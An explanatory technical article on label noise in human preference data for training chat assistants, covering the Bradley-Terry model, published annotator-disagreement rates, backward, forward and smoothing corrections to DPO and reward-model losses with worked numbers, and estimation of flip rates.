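# Label noise learning for human preference data, and how it differs from filtering labels before training

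## What is label noise in human feedback, and how much of it is there?

In machine learning, label noise means wrong labels in training data. Developers of chat assistants take a language model that has learned to predict text and train it further on human judgements. Annotators read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and the developers adjust the model to write more of the kind of answer people pick. Some picks are wrong because annotators misread questions, get tired, or stop reading. Label noise learning methods keep the wrong labels in the data, use a probability rule to describe how they arose, and change the training objective to allow for them. The alternative is to try to find the wrong labels and remove them before training.

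### The preference pair and the two losses

Human preference data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response the annotator preferred. In one pair from HH-RLHF, a set of dialogue comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022, a user who has been asking for date ideas says board games are a great one and asks, "Are there any others you'd recommend?" Response A suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together. Response B stays with board games and offers to design one for the couple. The recorded label is B. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) manually reviewed a sample of HH-RLHF in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* and classified this label as a human mistake, because only A answers the user's question.

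A reward model turns labels like this one into scores. It is a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y); developers then train the assistant to write responses that score highly. What links scores to labels is an assumption called the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring response an 88% chance, and a lead of 4 gives it 98%. In chess, a difference in Elo ratings likewise corresponds to a probability of winning.

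To train the reward model, developers adjust its scores so as to lower this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

In the loss, "chosen" means the response that the recorded label prefers, even if that label is wrong. Suppose the reward model already scores A above B by 2 on the board-games prompt. If the annotator had picked A, the loss on this pair would be 0.13 and training would push the two scores slightly further apart. The recorded label is B, so the loss is 2.13 and training pushes the scores about seven times as strongly, in the wrong direction. This push gets stronger as the model's score gap in favor of the right answer grows.

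Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. The developer trains the language model itself on the pairs and keeps a frozen copy of it from before this training. The score of a response is then how much more probable the response has become:

score(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the frozen copy, and β is a constant that the developer sets. The DPO loss is the loss above with these scores in place of r. So the mislabelled pair has the same effect, except that it pushes the assistant directly towards talking more about board games and less about hiking.

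### Close calls and flips

The Bradley-Terry model already includes randomness. If two replies to the same user both list sensible activities, but one is a little better written and scores 0.2 higher, the model gives that reply a 55% chance of being preferred. A hundred annotators would split about 55 to 45, and none of the 45 would have made a mistake in any useful sense. The loss is designed for this kind of disagreement, so with enough such labels, training settles on the correct gap of 0.2.

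A flip is an error on top of that: a recorded label that is the reverse of the one the annotator's true preference would have given. If it happens with probability ε, the flip rate, then the recorded labels follow a different rule:

P(recorded label is A) = (1 − ε) · σ(gap) + ε · (1 − σ(gap))

If ε = 0.1, the chance that A is recorded as the preferred response falls from 55% to 54% on the close pair, a change nobody would notice. On a pair with a gap of 4, it falls from 98% to 89%. Flips are easier to see on easy pairs because the plain Bradley-Terry formula predicts almost no labels favoring the lower-scoring response there.

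In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people to compare video clips one or two seconds long. When fitting their reward model, they assumed a 10% chance that a person answers uniformly at random, rather than estimating the rate from the labels. They reasoned that people err at some constant rate, even when the difference between the clips is extreme. A random answer is wrong half the time, so the assumption amounts to a flip rate of 5% and keeps the predicted probability of any label between 5% and 95%.

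Some definitions of label noise include close calls as well as flips. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) call a label noisy whenever it contradicts the ordering given by a "gold" reward model that they treat as the truth, so a close call counts as noise if the annotator picks the response with the lower score. One of their simulated annotators picks A with probability σ(gap/γ), where the gap is A's gold score minus B's and γ is a temperature. At γ = 1 this is the Bradley-Terry model with no flips. They reached a 30% noise rate on HH-RLHF's helpfulness prompts with γ = 1.06, and 20% on a summarisation task with γ = 0.9. If the gold model's scores are taken at face value, annotators who never flip a label would therefore show nearly 30% "noise" on the first task and a little over 20% on the second. Those are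 about the rates that people quote for real human data, although close calls were probably more common here than in many real datasets because each pair held two samples from the same small model.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, distinguish mislabelling from uncertainty. In their ε-mislabelled data, labels are reversed at random at rate ε. In their ω-uncertain data, labels are drawn from the logistic formula with the gap divided by ω, so a large ω makes them close to random. The distinction matters for repairing labels because a method that treats close calls as errors will change labels that weren't wrong.

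### Kinds of noise

The simplest assumption is the uniform flip: every pair has the same ε, whatever it contains. A slip of the mouse behaves like this.

Errors may instead concentrate on pairs of responses that are similar in quality. Gao and colleagues model this by adding an independent, normally distributed error to each response's score and having the annotator pick the response with the higher total. The annotator is wrong only when the errors outweigh the true gap in scores, so the choice is close to random on near-ties and almost never wrong on clear cases. They intended the model to describe labelling by imperfect reward models, though it would also fit a person with a rough sense of quality.

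Other label flips depend on content. Length is the best-known trigger, and the clearest demonstration comes from machine annotators. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) took 23 answers containing numbered lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list, adding no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. Because errors like these all go in the same direction, collecting more labels does not average them out. Yeh and colleagues describe a different case in HH-RLHF, where both responses give harmful advice or both are irrelevant. Annotators had no "both are bad" option, so they picked arbitrarily, and the labels on such pairs are little better than random.

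Noise is pair-dependent (the literature says instance-dependent) when its rate varies with the prompt and responses. Errors on close pairs are a special case. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that preference data typically has this kind of noise, because annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts.

Finally, the flip rate can depend on the annotator. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) started with 972 judgements from paid online participants, who compared chatbot answers to their own past questions. The researchers discarded 151 of the judgements, about 16%, for incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks and other abnormal behaviour. A real dataset will contain all of these kinds of noise in unknown proportions.

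### What the published rates measure

Nobody records an annotator's true preference, so nobody can count flips directly. The published figures measure something nearby, usually how often two people disagree.

The most quoted agreement figure comes from the MT-Bench study, where 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models. Excluding ties, two labellers agreed 81% of the time. The other 19% is a disagreement rate, not an error rate. If one answer in every pair were clearly better and labellers erred independently at rate ε, two of them would disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so 19% disagreement would imply an ε of about 11%. But if nobody flipped a label and every pair had a Bradley-Terry gap of 2, two labellers would still agree only 79% of the time. The 81% figure is therefore compatible with a flip rate anywhere from zero to about 11%, or higher if labellers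 tend to make the same mistakes.

Since 2024, papers in the field have repeated the estimate that 20 to 40% of preference pairs used in training are noisy. Gao and colleagues reached that range by compiling noise rates from earlier work, while also showing that noise at those levels makes trained models considerably worse. Their figure for humans is 19–37%, which they attribute to crowd workers on MT-Bench. These are evidently disagreement rates, obtained by subtracting from 100 the 81% agreement without ties and the 63% agreement with ties. The MT-Bench labellers were graduate students, whom that study rated above the average crowd worker. Most of the compilation's other entries measure how often reward models and AI judges disagree with human labels. The range is useful as history, but as an estimate of the flip rate in human data it is almost certainly too high for the MT-Bench labellers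 and provides little information about other labellers.

Newer datasets report agreement figures that look very different because they were computed differently. *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data automatically, had people label 300 random samples and found agreement approaching 80%, similar to MT-Bench. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, with 1 as perfect agreement, and the weighting penalises a small difference in strength of preference much less than a reversal. But the team collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those lay far apart, so the 0.890 covers only the judgements that remained. Wang and colleagues give this filtering as one reason for the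 high score, along with strict recruitment and quality control.

The *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study took a more direct approach by having ten participants judge the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They favoured the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first said "much better" and 58.6% where they had said "slightly better". Differences in taste between people cannot explain the changes, since each person is compared with themselves. However, the sample is tiny, and a switch to "about the same" counts as disagreement.

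Label noise can also be gauged by comparing crowd workers' labels with experts' labels. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a single-author preprint, does this with MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. On the 2,885 items where both groups were internally unanimous, the experts' label differed from the crowd's 23.6% of the time, and the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Independent mistakes rarely produce opposite winners. If every item had a clear right answer and each annotator had a 10% chance of flipping it, this would happen on about 2% of such items. Close calls, or groups that judge by different standards, seem likelier causes. The experts' labels are also hard to treat as a gold standard, because on the full dataset the two experts on an item disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time (counting a tie against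 a win as disagreement).

Jha's data also shows no clear concentration of disagreement on close pairs. Expert and crowd labels differed 48% to 51% of the time, whether the two models behind the responses were evenly matched or far apart. But in the MT-Bench study, agreement between GPT-4 and humans rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap between the models widened. The MT-Bench analysis left out ties, while Jha's count depends on a rule for breaking them, which may explain part of the conflict. The retest figures also suggest more noise on close pairs, but 75 judgements are too few to be conclusive.

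### Why a flagged label is not a proven error

Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, an open-source library, to count likely label errors in five public datasets. Cleanlab flags an item when a classifier confidently predicts a different label from the recorded one.

| Dataset | Share flagged | Flagged items out of all items | Labelled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 47.77% | 169,809 of 355,456 | people |
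| HH-RLHF | 38.97% | 125,334 of 321,600 | people |
| UltraFeedback | 6.09% | 5,957 of 97,816 | a language model |
| HelpSteer | 3.58% | 1,013 of 28,264 | people |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.44% | 1,702 of 118,251 | people and a language model |

Pan and colleagues say only that the flagged items "potentially" contain noise. They are right to be cautious, because a flag means that a label and a classifier disagree, and either could be wrong. A classifier that couldn't tell good responses from bad would disagree with about half of a balanced set of labels, and the share flagged in SHP, which draws on online forums, is not far from that.

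Pan and colleagues also label single responses rather than preference pairs. They apparently split the HH-RLHF pairs in two, since their 321,600 items are about twice the 161,000 training pairs that Gao and colleagues count in that dataset. That would be a serious problem, because "chosen" in HH-RLHF means better than one particular alternative. A good response that lost to an excellent one is labeled "rejected", and a classifier given only that response would treat the label as wrong. The three datasets with low noise rates, HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, avoid this problem because they come with ratings of individual responses. Part of the difference may still be real, since *HelpSteer* (2023) put every annotation through at least two human reviews. But the table can't show how much of HH-RLHF's 38.97% is error. For comparison, Im and Li cite earlier work that puts the noise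 in the same dataset at more than 25%.

Reading the pairs by hand is slower and gives a different result. When Yeh and colleagues examined samples with low agreement between annotators, they traced 28% to subjective questions, 29% to people applying different criteria, and 37% to people setting different thresholds for the same criterion. If those categories don't overlap, outright mistakes and all other causes account for at most 6%, and it is doubtful that the other 94% should be called noise. Even the board-games pair is ambiguous. Yeh and colleagues paraphrase the user as asking for other activities, but the logged question was whether there were "any others". An annotator who took that to mean other board games had a good reason to choose B.

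### Two responses to noise

Correction keeps every pair and changes the training loss, with the aim of reaching the solution that clean labels would have given. The change is based on a noise model, which specifies the probability of each recorded label given the true one. This requires an estimate of the flip rate, but not knowing which individual labels are wrong.

To filter preference data, the developer judges which pairs are unreliable before training starts, removes them, and trains with the ordinary loss on the rest. The developer can also relabel a suspect pair, which means reversing its label instead of dropping it. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) groups both methods under preference data cleaning.

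## How can a changed loss cancel out wrong labels?

It is easy to see what each correction does if we assume that every label is equally likely to be flipped and that the developer knows the flip rate ε, which is below one half (at one half, the labels would carry no information). Real data rarely meets these conditions, and finding ε is a separate problem.

### Backward correction

For a pair of responses, A and B, scored by the current model, loss(A) is the ordinary loss if the label is A, and loss(B) is the ordinary loss if the label is B. The developer wants two replacement losses, new(A) and new(B), to use on recorded labels. Averaged over the possible flips, the replacement loss should equal the ordinary loss on the true label.

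If the true label is A, the record shows A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε. If the true label is B, the probabilities swap. So the replacement losses have to satisfy two equations:

(1 − ε) · new(A) + ε · new(B) = loss(A)

ε · new(A) + (1 − ε) · new(B) = loss(B)

Multiply the upper equation by 1 − ε and the lower one by ε, then subtract. The new(B) terms disappear, and the left side becomes ((1 − ε)² − ε²) · new(A), which simplifies to (1 − 2ε) · new(A). Therefore

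new(A) = [ (1 − ε) · loss(A) − ε · loss(B) ] / (1 − 2ε)

and new(B) is the same expression with A and B exchanged.

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) derived this formula for any problem with two classes. Its version lets the two classes flip at different rates, so the denominator is one minus the sum of the rates. A single rate is enough for preference pairs if the order in which annotators see the responses doesn't affect their mistakes. The name "backward correction" comes from *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2017).

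Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, put the DPO loss into the formula and called the result robust DPO, or rDPO:

rDPO loss = [ (1 − ε) · (DPO loss on the recorded label) − ε · (DPO loss on the reversed label) ] / (1 − 2ε)

The same recipe works for a reward model.

Suppose ε = 0.2 and the model gives A a 90% chance of being preferred. The ordinary loss is 0.105 if the label is A and 2.303 if it is B. The formula changes these to −0.627 and 3.035. When the true label is A, the recorded label is A 80% of the time, so the average loss is 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035 = 0.105, which is the clean loss for A. When the true label is B, the average is 0.2 × (−0.627) + 0.8 × 3.035 = 2.303, the clean loss for B. The loss for label A has to be negative to offset the large loss added when a true A is recorded as B.

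### Forward correction

Unlike backward correction, which recombines the losses, forward correction changes the model's prediction before computing the loss. Let p be the model's probability that the annotator truly prefers A. Under the flip rule introduced earlier, the recorded label is A with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). The forward loss is the negative log of the predicted probability of the recorded label. With ε = 0.2 and p = 0.9, the predicted probability of a recorded A is 74%, and no value of p can move it above 80% or below 20%. After training, the developer drops the flip adjustment and uses p or the underlying scores directly.

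Patrini and colleagues also named this method, but preference learning has used it for just as long. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 allowance for random answers was a forward correction with ε = 0.05. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to DPO as FA-DPO, with a flip rate that can differ from pair to pair.

### Label smoothing

A simpler idea came from Eric Mitchell, who proposed conservative DPO, or cDPO, in a 2023 note. It is a form of label smoothing, an established technique in which the developer trains on a softened label, such as 80% A and 20% B, in place of a definite A:

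cDPO loss = (1 − ε) · (DPO loss on the recorded label) + ε · (DPO loss on the reversed label)

The cDPO loss differs from the rDPO loss only in having a plus sign instead of a minus and in not being divided by 1 − 2ε. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that the cDPO loss is never smaller than the forward loss, so a developer could regard it as a cautious substitute. But the two losses have their minimums at different points.

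### Where unlimited data lead

Imagine that annotators who never flip would prefer A to B 90% of the time, and that ε = 0.2. The recorded labels then favour A with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. With unlimited labels for this comparison, the average DPO loss is

−0.74 · log p − 0.26 · log(1 − p)

and it is lowest at p = 0.74. Plain DPO learns the recorded preference, flips included.

Under cDPO, the weight on log p is 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644, so p settles at 0.644 because smoothing adds the noise a second time. Under rDPO, the weight is (0.8 × 0.74 − 0.2 × 0.26) / 0.6 = 0.9. Under forward correction, p settles where 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.74, which also gives p = 0.9.

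| Loss | Learned probability of preferring A | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| cDPO | 0.644 | 0.59 |
| rDPO (backward) | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Forward | 0.90 | 2.20 |

All four losses rank A as better. This is expected, because Natarajan and colleagues prove a result which implies that flipping labels at a uniform rate below one half doesn't change the best guess about the winner. A developer who had unlimited data and only wanted to know the winner of each comparison would have little reason to correct for the flips.

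The size of the gap matters for training an assistant, though. Reinforcement learning balances higher scores against staying close to the original model, and that balance changes if the gaps are half as large as they should be. Multiplying every score by a constant won't fix this, because flips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. Suppose A leads B by 2.20 and B leads a third response, C, by the same amount. A then leads C by 4.39, which means a 98.8% chance of winning. After flips, the recorded rates are 74%, 74% and 79.3%. Scores that fit both 74% figures imply that A beats C 89% of the time, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons, and the plain Bradley-Terry model is wrong for flipped labels even with unlimited data.

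### Is the forward loss biased?

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues decide against the forward loss because it is biased, a fault they also find in cDPO. Xu and colleagues later prove that the forward loss leads to the same solution as clean labels. Both claims are correct, because a biased loss can still lead to the same solution.

A loss is biased here if its average over the possible flips differs from the clean loss on the same pair. In the worked example, the forward loss is 0.301 if the recorded label is A and 1.347 if it is B. When the true label is A, these average to 0.510, while the clean loss is 0.105, so the forward loss is biased.

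For training, however, only the location of the lowest loss matters. The average forward loss is lowest when the predicted probability of each recorded label matches its actual frequency. Unless ε is one half, every value of p gives a different prediction for the recorded label, so only the true p can produce the match. Xu and colleagues prove this formally by writing the flip probabilities as a two-by-two matrix, which is invertible unless ε is one half, and then applying a theorem of Patrini and colleagues.

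The forward result depends on having the right ε and a model that can represent the true probabilities. Backward correction also requires the right ε, but its average loss equals the clean loss at every setting of the model's parameters. The best setting is therefore the one that clean labels would have selected, even if the model is too simple to fit human preferences. With such a model, forward correction may select a different setting. No reward model fits people's preferences exactly, so backward correction has the better theory in this respect, though it has weaknesses with finite data.

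### How hard each loss pushes

A training step changes the scores in proportion to the slope of the loss. Let p now stand for the model's probability that the recorded winner is preferred, whether or not that label is correct. The push towards the recorded winner is then:

- Plain DPO: 1 − p
- cDPO: 1 − p − ε
- rDPO: 1 − p + ε / (1 − 2ε)
- Forward: (1 − p) · (1 − 2ε)p / ( (1 − 2ε)p + ε )

Because DPO uses the logistic function, the loss on the reversed label equals the loss on the recorded label plus the score gap. The rDPO loss is therefore the DPO loss minus ε/(1 − 2ε) times the gap, which rewards widening the gap at a constant rate. The cDPO loss is the DPO loss plus ε times the gap, which penalizes widening it at a constant rate. With ε = 0.2, the pushes on the gap are as follows.

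| Model's probability for the recorded winner | Plain DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

In DPO every gap starts at zero, so training begins in the middle row. Suppose the model has since reached the correct answer in the worked example and gives A 90%. The recorded labels favour A 74% of the time, and under rDPO each of those labels pushes A's lead up by 0.43. The other 26% each push it down by 1.23. The upward total (0.74 × 0.43) and the downward total (0.26 × 1.23) are both 0.32, so the model stays where it is. Forward correction also balances, but with totals of only 0.05 in each direction. Under plain DPO the upward total is 0.07 and the downward total is 0.23, so the model moves back towards 74%.

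The two corrections cancel out wrong labels in nearly opposite ways. Forward correction makes only a small update when the model is confident that a label is wrong. Backward correction makes a larger update than plain DPO on every pair, including the flipped ones, and relies on the correctly labelled majority to outweigh them. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO moves more aggressively in the wrong direction on a flipped pair, but argue that it moves faster in the right direction on average because flips are the minority.

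In the earlier date-ideas example, the recorded label favours more board games, but the model already scores the other response higher by 2. With ε = 0.2, the push in the wrong direction is 0.88 under plain DPO, 1.21 under rDPO and 0.23 under forward correction. The drawback of forward correction's smaller push is that a model that is confidently wrong about a pair will also learn slowly from a correct label.

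### A loss with no floor

The ordinary loss can't fall below zero, so once the recorded winner is far ahead, widening the gap barely lowers it. The backward loss keeps falling as the gap widens, by ε/(1 − 2ε) for each unit of gap. At ε = 0.2, the loss is about −3.3 for a gap of 10 and −33 for a gap of 100.

This is consistent with the guarantee that the backward loss averages to the clean loss, which is never negative, because the guarantee applies when the same gap is scored against both possible labels in the right proportions. A typical dataset has only one label for each pair. A small model has to use the same few parameters for thousands of similar pairs, so correct and flipped labels push those parameters in opposite directions and the cancellation works. A large neural network can memorise pairs individually. It can give every recorded winner an enormous lead, including the mislabelled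 ones, and the loss will keep falling. The push to widen the gap never fades, and at ε = 0.2 it stays above a third however large the gap becomes.

The published theory avoids the problem by assuming that the losses or scores are bounded. Natarajan and colleagues state their result for bounded losses, and the logistic loss is bounded only if the scores are. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the model's scores stay within a fixed range. In practice, a developer could impose such a range, or stop training before the model memorises much.

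Another remedy is the forward loss. At ε = 0.2 it always lies between 0.22 and 1.61, which limits how much the loss can fall on any one pair. Memorising a flipped label still lowers it, from 1.35 to 0.22 if the model initially gave the right answer a probability of 90%. However, the higher the probability the model gives the right answer, the weaker the push towards memorising the wrong label, so memorising is slower but still possible.

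Natarajan and colleagues prove that the backward version of the logistic loss is convex in the score, so its curve is bowl-shaped and has no false low points. The forward loss can't be convex, because its curve levels off at both ends. For a linear model, this difference could decide whether training finds the best solution. It matters less for a neural network, since even the ordinary loss is not convex in the network's weights.

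### The price of dividing by 1 − 2ε

Flips pull every recorded probability towards one half. In the worked example, the true probability is 0.40 above one half, but the recorded one is only 0.24 above, which is 0.40 × (1 − 2ε). Dividing the recorded distance from one half by 1 − 2ε undoes this, but it also magnifies the random error in a finite sample.

The same factor turns up in the error bound that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove for rDPO. In its simplest form, the bound covers log-linear models, which compute the log-probability of a response, up to normalisation, as a weighted sum of fixed features. If the data vary enough to pin down every weight, then with high probability

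error in the weights ≤ constant · 1 / ( γβ(1 − 2ε) ) · √(d/n)

where d is the number of weights, n is the number of pairs, and β is the constant from the DPO loss. The remaining symbol, γ, is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the gaps that the model can produce. Setting ε to zero gives the bound for plain DPO on clean labels. Flips therefore multiply the bound by 1/(1 − 2ε), and to bring it back down the developer needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs. That is 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1, 2.8 at 0.2, 6.25 at 0.3 and 25 at 0.4.

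These multiples compare one upper bound with another, so they needn't match the actual increase in the number of labels needed. That increase can be calculated exactly for a simple task, estimating how often people prefer A to B from repeated labels. At ε = 0.2, the task takes 2.8 times as many labels if people are evenly split, the same as in the bound, and 5.9 times as many if they prefer A 90% of the time. Clean labels vary little when the preference is clear, so flips increase the variance by a larger proportion.

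The losses also become more variable. In the worked example, the backward loss averages 0.105 when the true label is A, but each individual loss is either −0.627 or 3.035, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the variance is bounded before the division by 1 − 2ε. After the division, it grows without limit as ε approaches one half.

The bound also extends to the quality of the responses, which is what developers care about. For log-linear models, the trained model's average reward falls short of the best achievable by at most an amount that contains the same factor, provided the starting model's responses are varied enough to cover all the features. The guarantee is weaker for neural networks, because the bound then includes a term that doesn't vanish however much data there is. The bound can also be far too loose to predict any particular error,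 because the slope γ is about 0.018 if the model can produce gaps as large as 4, and about 0.0003 at gaps of 8, but the way the bound depends on ε is still informative.

### The 2024 experiments

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues first tried rDPO on film reviews. They had GPT-2-large, a small language model from 2019, continue the opening words of IMDb reviews, and used a separate sentiment classifier's scores as the ground truth for which continuation was more positive. After dropping near-ties, they had 12,000 pairs. They trained on 10,000 of these, flipping each label with probability 0.4.

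After 1,000 training steps, reviews from plain DPO had a mean sentiment score of 0.88, compared with 0.83 for cDPO and 0.99 for rDPO. Plain DPO trained on unflipped labels also reached 0.99. SLiC and IPO, which don't model flips, scored 0.90 and 0.82. The team also trained reward models on the flipped labels and used them for reinforcement learning. The scores were 0.78 with the plain loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with backward correction, compared with 0.99 for clean labels. Smoothing helped the reward model even though it hurt DPO, and the limits worked out above do not explain why.

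This test favoured the method. The flips were uniform, as the method assumes, and because near-ties had been removed, almost every label was clear-cut before the flipping. Training also lasted only 1.6 passes over the data, so the missing floor had little chance to cause problems.

The second test used the HH-RLHF dialogues, whose flip rate nobody knows. The team tried four rates from 0.1 to 0.4 and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on a subset of the test data. They then measured how much each method raised the starting model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses. For Llama-2-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge, the improvement was 51.2% for rDPO, 45.8% for plain DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. The methods ranked the same for GPT-2-large, but the differences were smaller. Picking the rate on test data gives rDPO some advantage, and cDPO had to use the rate that suited rDPO.

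These experiments showed that backward correction can work on language models. They didn't include the forward loss, so they couldn't show which correction is better. When Xu and colleagues later retested rDPO with label flips that depended on the pair, the results were mixed.

### What *Unbiased Alignment* adds

A more recent paper supplies something close to the missing comparison, although it doesn't present itself that way. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, begin with a model that has learned from flipped labels. They work out how its score gaps relate to the clean ones, and substitute that relation into the ordinary loss. The result is

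loss = −log[ (e^gap + a) / (e^gap + 1) ], where a = ε / (1 − ε)

They call this loss URM when it trains a reward model and UDPO when it trains the language model directly. The fraction in the brackets equals the forward prediction for the recorded label divided by 1 − ε. The loss therefore differs from the forward loss only by a constant, which has no effect on training. "Unbiased" in the title refers to the solution that training reaches, but the loss itself is biased in the sense that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues use.

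The experiments used HH-RLHF's helpfulness dialogues and TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries, with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped on top of whatever errors were already there. GPT-5 compared the outputs with those of the starting model. To test a reward model, Wang and colleagues had the starting model write 20 responses and let the reward model pick one. Averaged over both datasets and all three flip levels, the win rates were:

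| Training | Plain loss | Label smoothing | Backward | Forward (URM or UDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama-3.2-3B | 75.5% | 75.7% | 75.7% | 79.4% |
| Reward model, Qwen-3-1.7B | 63.9% | 65.0% | 65.9% | 70.1% |
| DPO, Llama-3.2-3B | 71.4% | 70.7% | 84.7% | 85.9% |
| DPO, Qwen-3-1.7B | 65.9% | 63.6% | 74.5% | 79.4% |

Both corrections aim at the same solution, so the differences between the last two columns presumably come from how they behave on finite data. Forward correction is ahead of backward correction in every row, by about four points for the reward models, five for DPO on Qwen and one for DPO on Llama. These models trained for three passes over the data, so memorisation may plausibly explain why the backward loss does worse, but the paper doesn't isolate its effect.

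Results on larger models were similar. On UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset, a Llama-3.1-8B reward model won 68.9% of comparisons with the plain loss, 63.6% with backward correction and 72.5% with forward correction. On Qwen-3-8B the figures were 54.3%, 63.9% and 64.6%, so backward correction did worse than the plain loss on Llama but better on Qwen. In a small check on 100 prompts, human judges gave UDPO a win rate of 67.6%, against 62.6% for plain DPO. When the team used the reward model in a full round of reinforcement learning, URM beat the plain loss by five to eight points at all three flip levels.

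UDPO's gains over plain DPO may come partly from fixing other weaknesses of DPO, rather than from cancelling flips. On TL;DR without any added flips, Llama-3.2-3B's win rate was 72.2% with plain DPO and 86.3% with UDPO. IPO, which trains towards a fixed target gap and uses no flip rate, reached 86.5%. Dr. DPO, another robust method, also beat UDPO on the same task at 40% flips, by 82.9% to 77.2%.

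The gradient of the forward loss never exceeds (1 − √a)/(1 + √a) in size. This limit is a third at ε = 0.2 (a = 0.25) but only 0.056 at a = 0.8, where training would be very slow. Wang and colleagues therefore rescale the loss to bring the maximum back to 1, and they recommend that practitioners use the rescaled version with a = 0.8.

That value of a amounts to assuming that 44% of labels are flipped, far more than most datasets are likely to contain. They justify this with their other addition, a proof that setting the rate too high does no harm. The proof assumes that every pair has a clear winner, which annotators would always choose if they never made mistakes, so it doesn't cover close calls. Suppose people truly split 60–40 in favour of A, and the real flip rate is 20%. The labels then favour A 56% of the time. A forward loss with a = 0.8 can't predict more than 55.6% for any label,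 so it gets closest by making A's lead as large as possible. With enough data and training, the model would learn a 60% preference as a certainty.

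## Where do the flip rates come from?

Forward and backward correction both need the flip rate ε, and the recorded labels don't reveal it by themselves. In the worked example from the previous section, 74% of the recorded labels favour A. If p is the probability that an annotator truly prefers A, then

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = 0.74

Very different combinations of p and ε satisfy this equation:

| True probability p | Flip rate ε | Interpretation |
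|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0 | Tastes differ and nobody makes mistakes |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | Most people prefer A, and some labels are wrong |
| 1.00 | 0.26 | Everyone prefers A, and every label for B is wrong |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | Most people prefer B, and most labels are wrong |

Even unlimited labels of the same kind would only confirm the 74%. They would not determine p or ε uniquely, which means that neither is identifiable. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) makes the same point for any number of classes. The noise transition matrix is a table that gives the probability of each recorded label for each true label. With two labels and uniform flips, its entries are 1 − ε for a correct label and ε for a wrong one. A developer can fit the matrix and the true probabilities together until they reproduce the recorded frequencies, but both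 estimates may still be wrong.

Assuming that ε is below one half rules out the last row. The labels also limit ε to at most 0.26, because a flip rate of ε keeps every recorded probability between ε and 1 − ε. The developer needs other information to narrow the range further.

### Anchor points

The ceiling is most useful on pairs with an obvious answer. If everyone truly prefers A, the share of labels favouring B is exactly ε. An example whose true label is certain is called an anchor point. A developer could create some, for instance by pairing good answers with gibberish, and count how often annotators choose the gibberish. However, annotators may be more careful with these pairs than with ordinary ones.

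Without planted examples, developers usually look for anchor points in the data. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The developer trains a classifier to predict the recorded labels and treats the example with the highest predicted probability as an anchor point. If that probability is 0.8, the estimate of ε is 0.2.

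This makes the estimate depend on a single prediction, and taking the maximum tends to select one that is too high. A network that has memorised some labels may give one of them a probability of 0.99, which would put ε at 0.01. Estimating a probability accurately at a single point is also hard in principle. De Juan and colleagues cite a result that the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(2α+d)), where n is the number of examples, d the number of input dimensions and α a measure of how smoothly the probability varies. With α = 1 and only ten dimensions, halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data.

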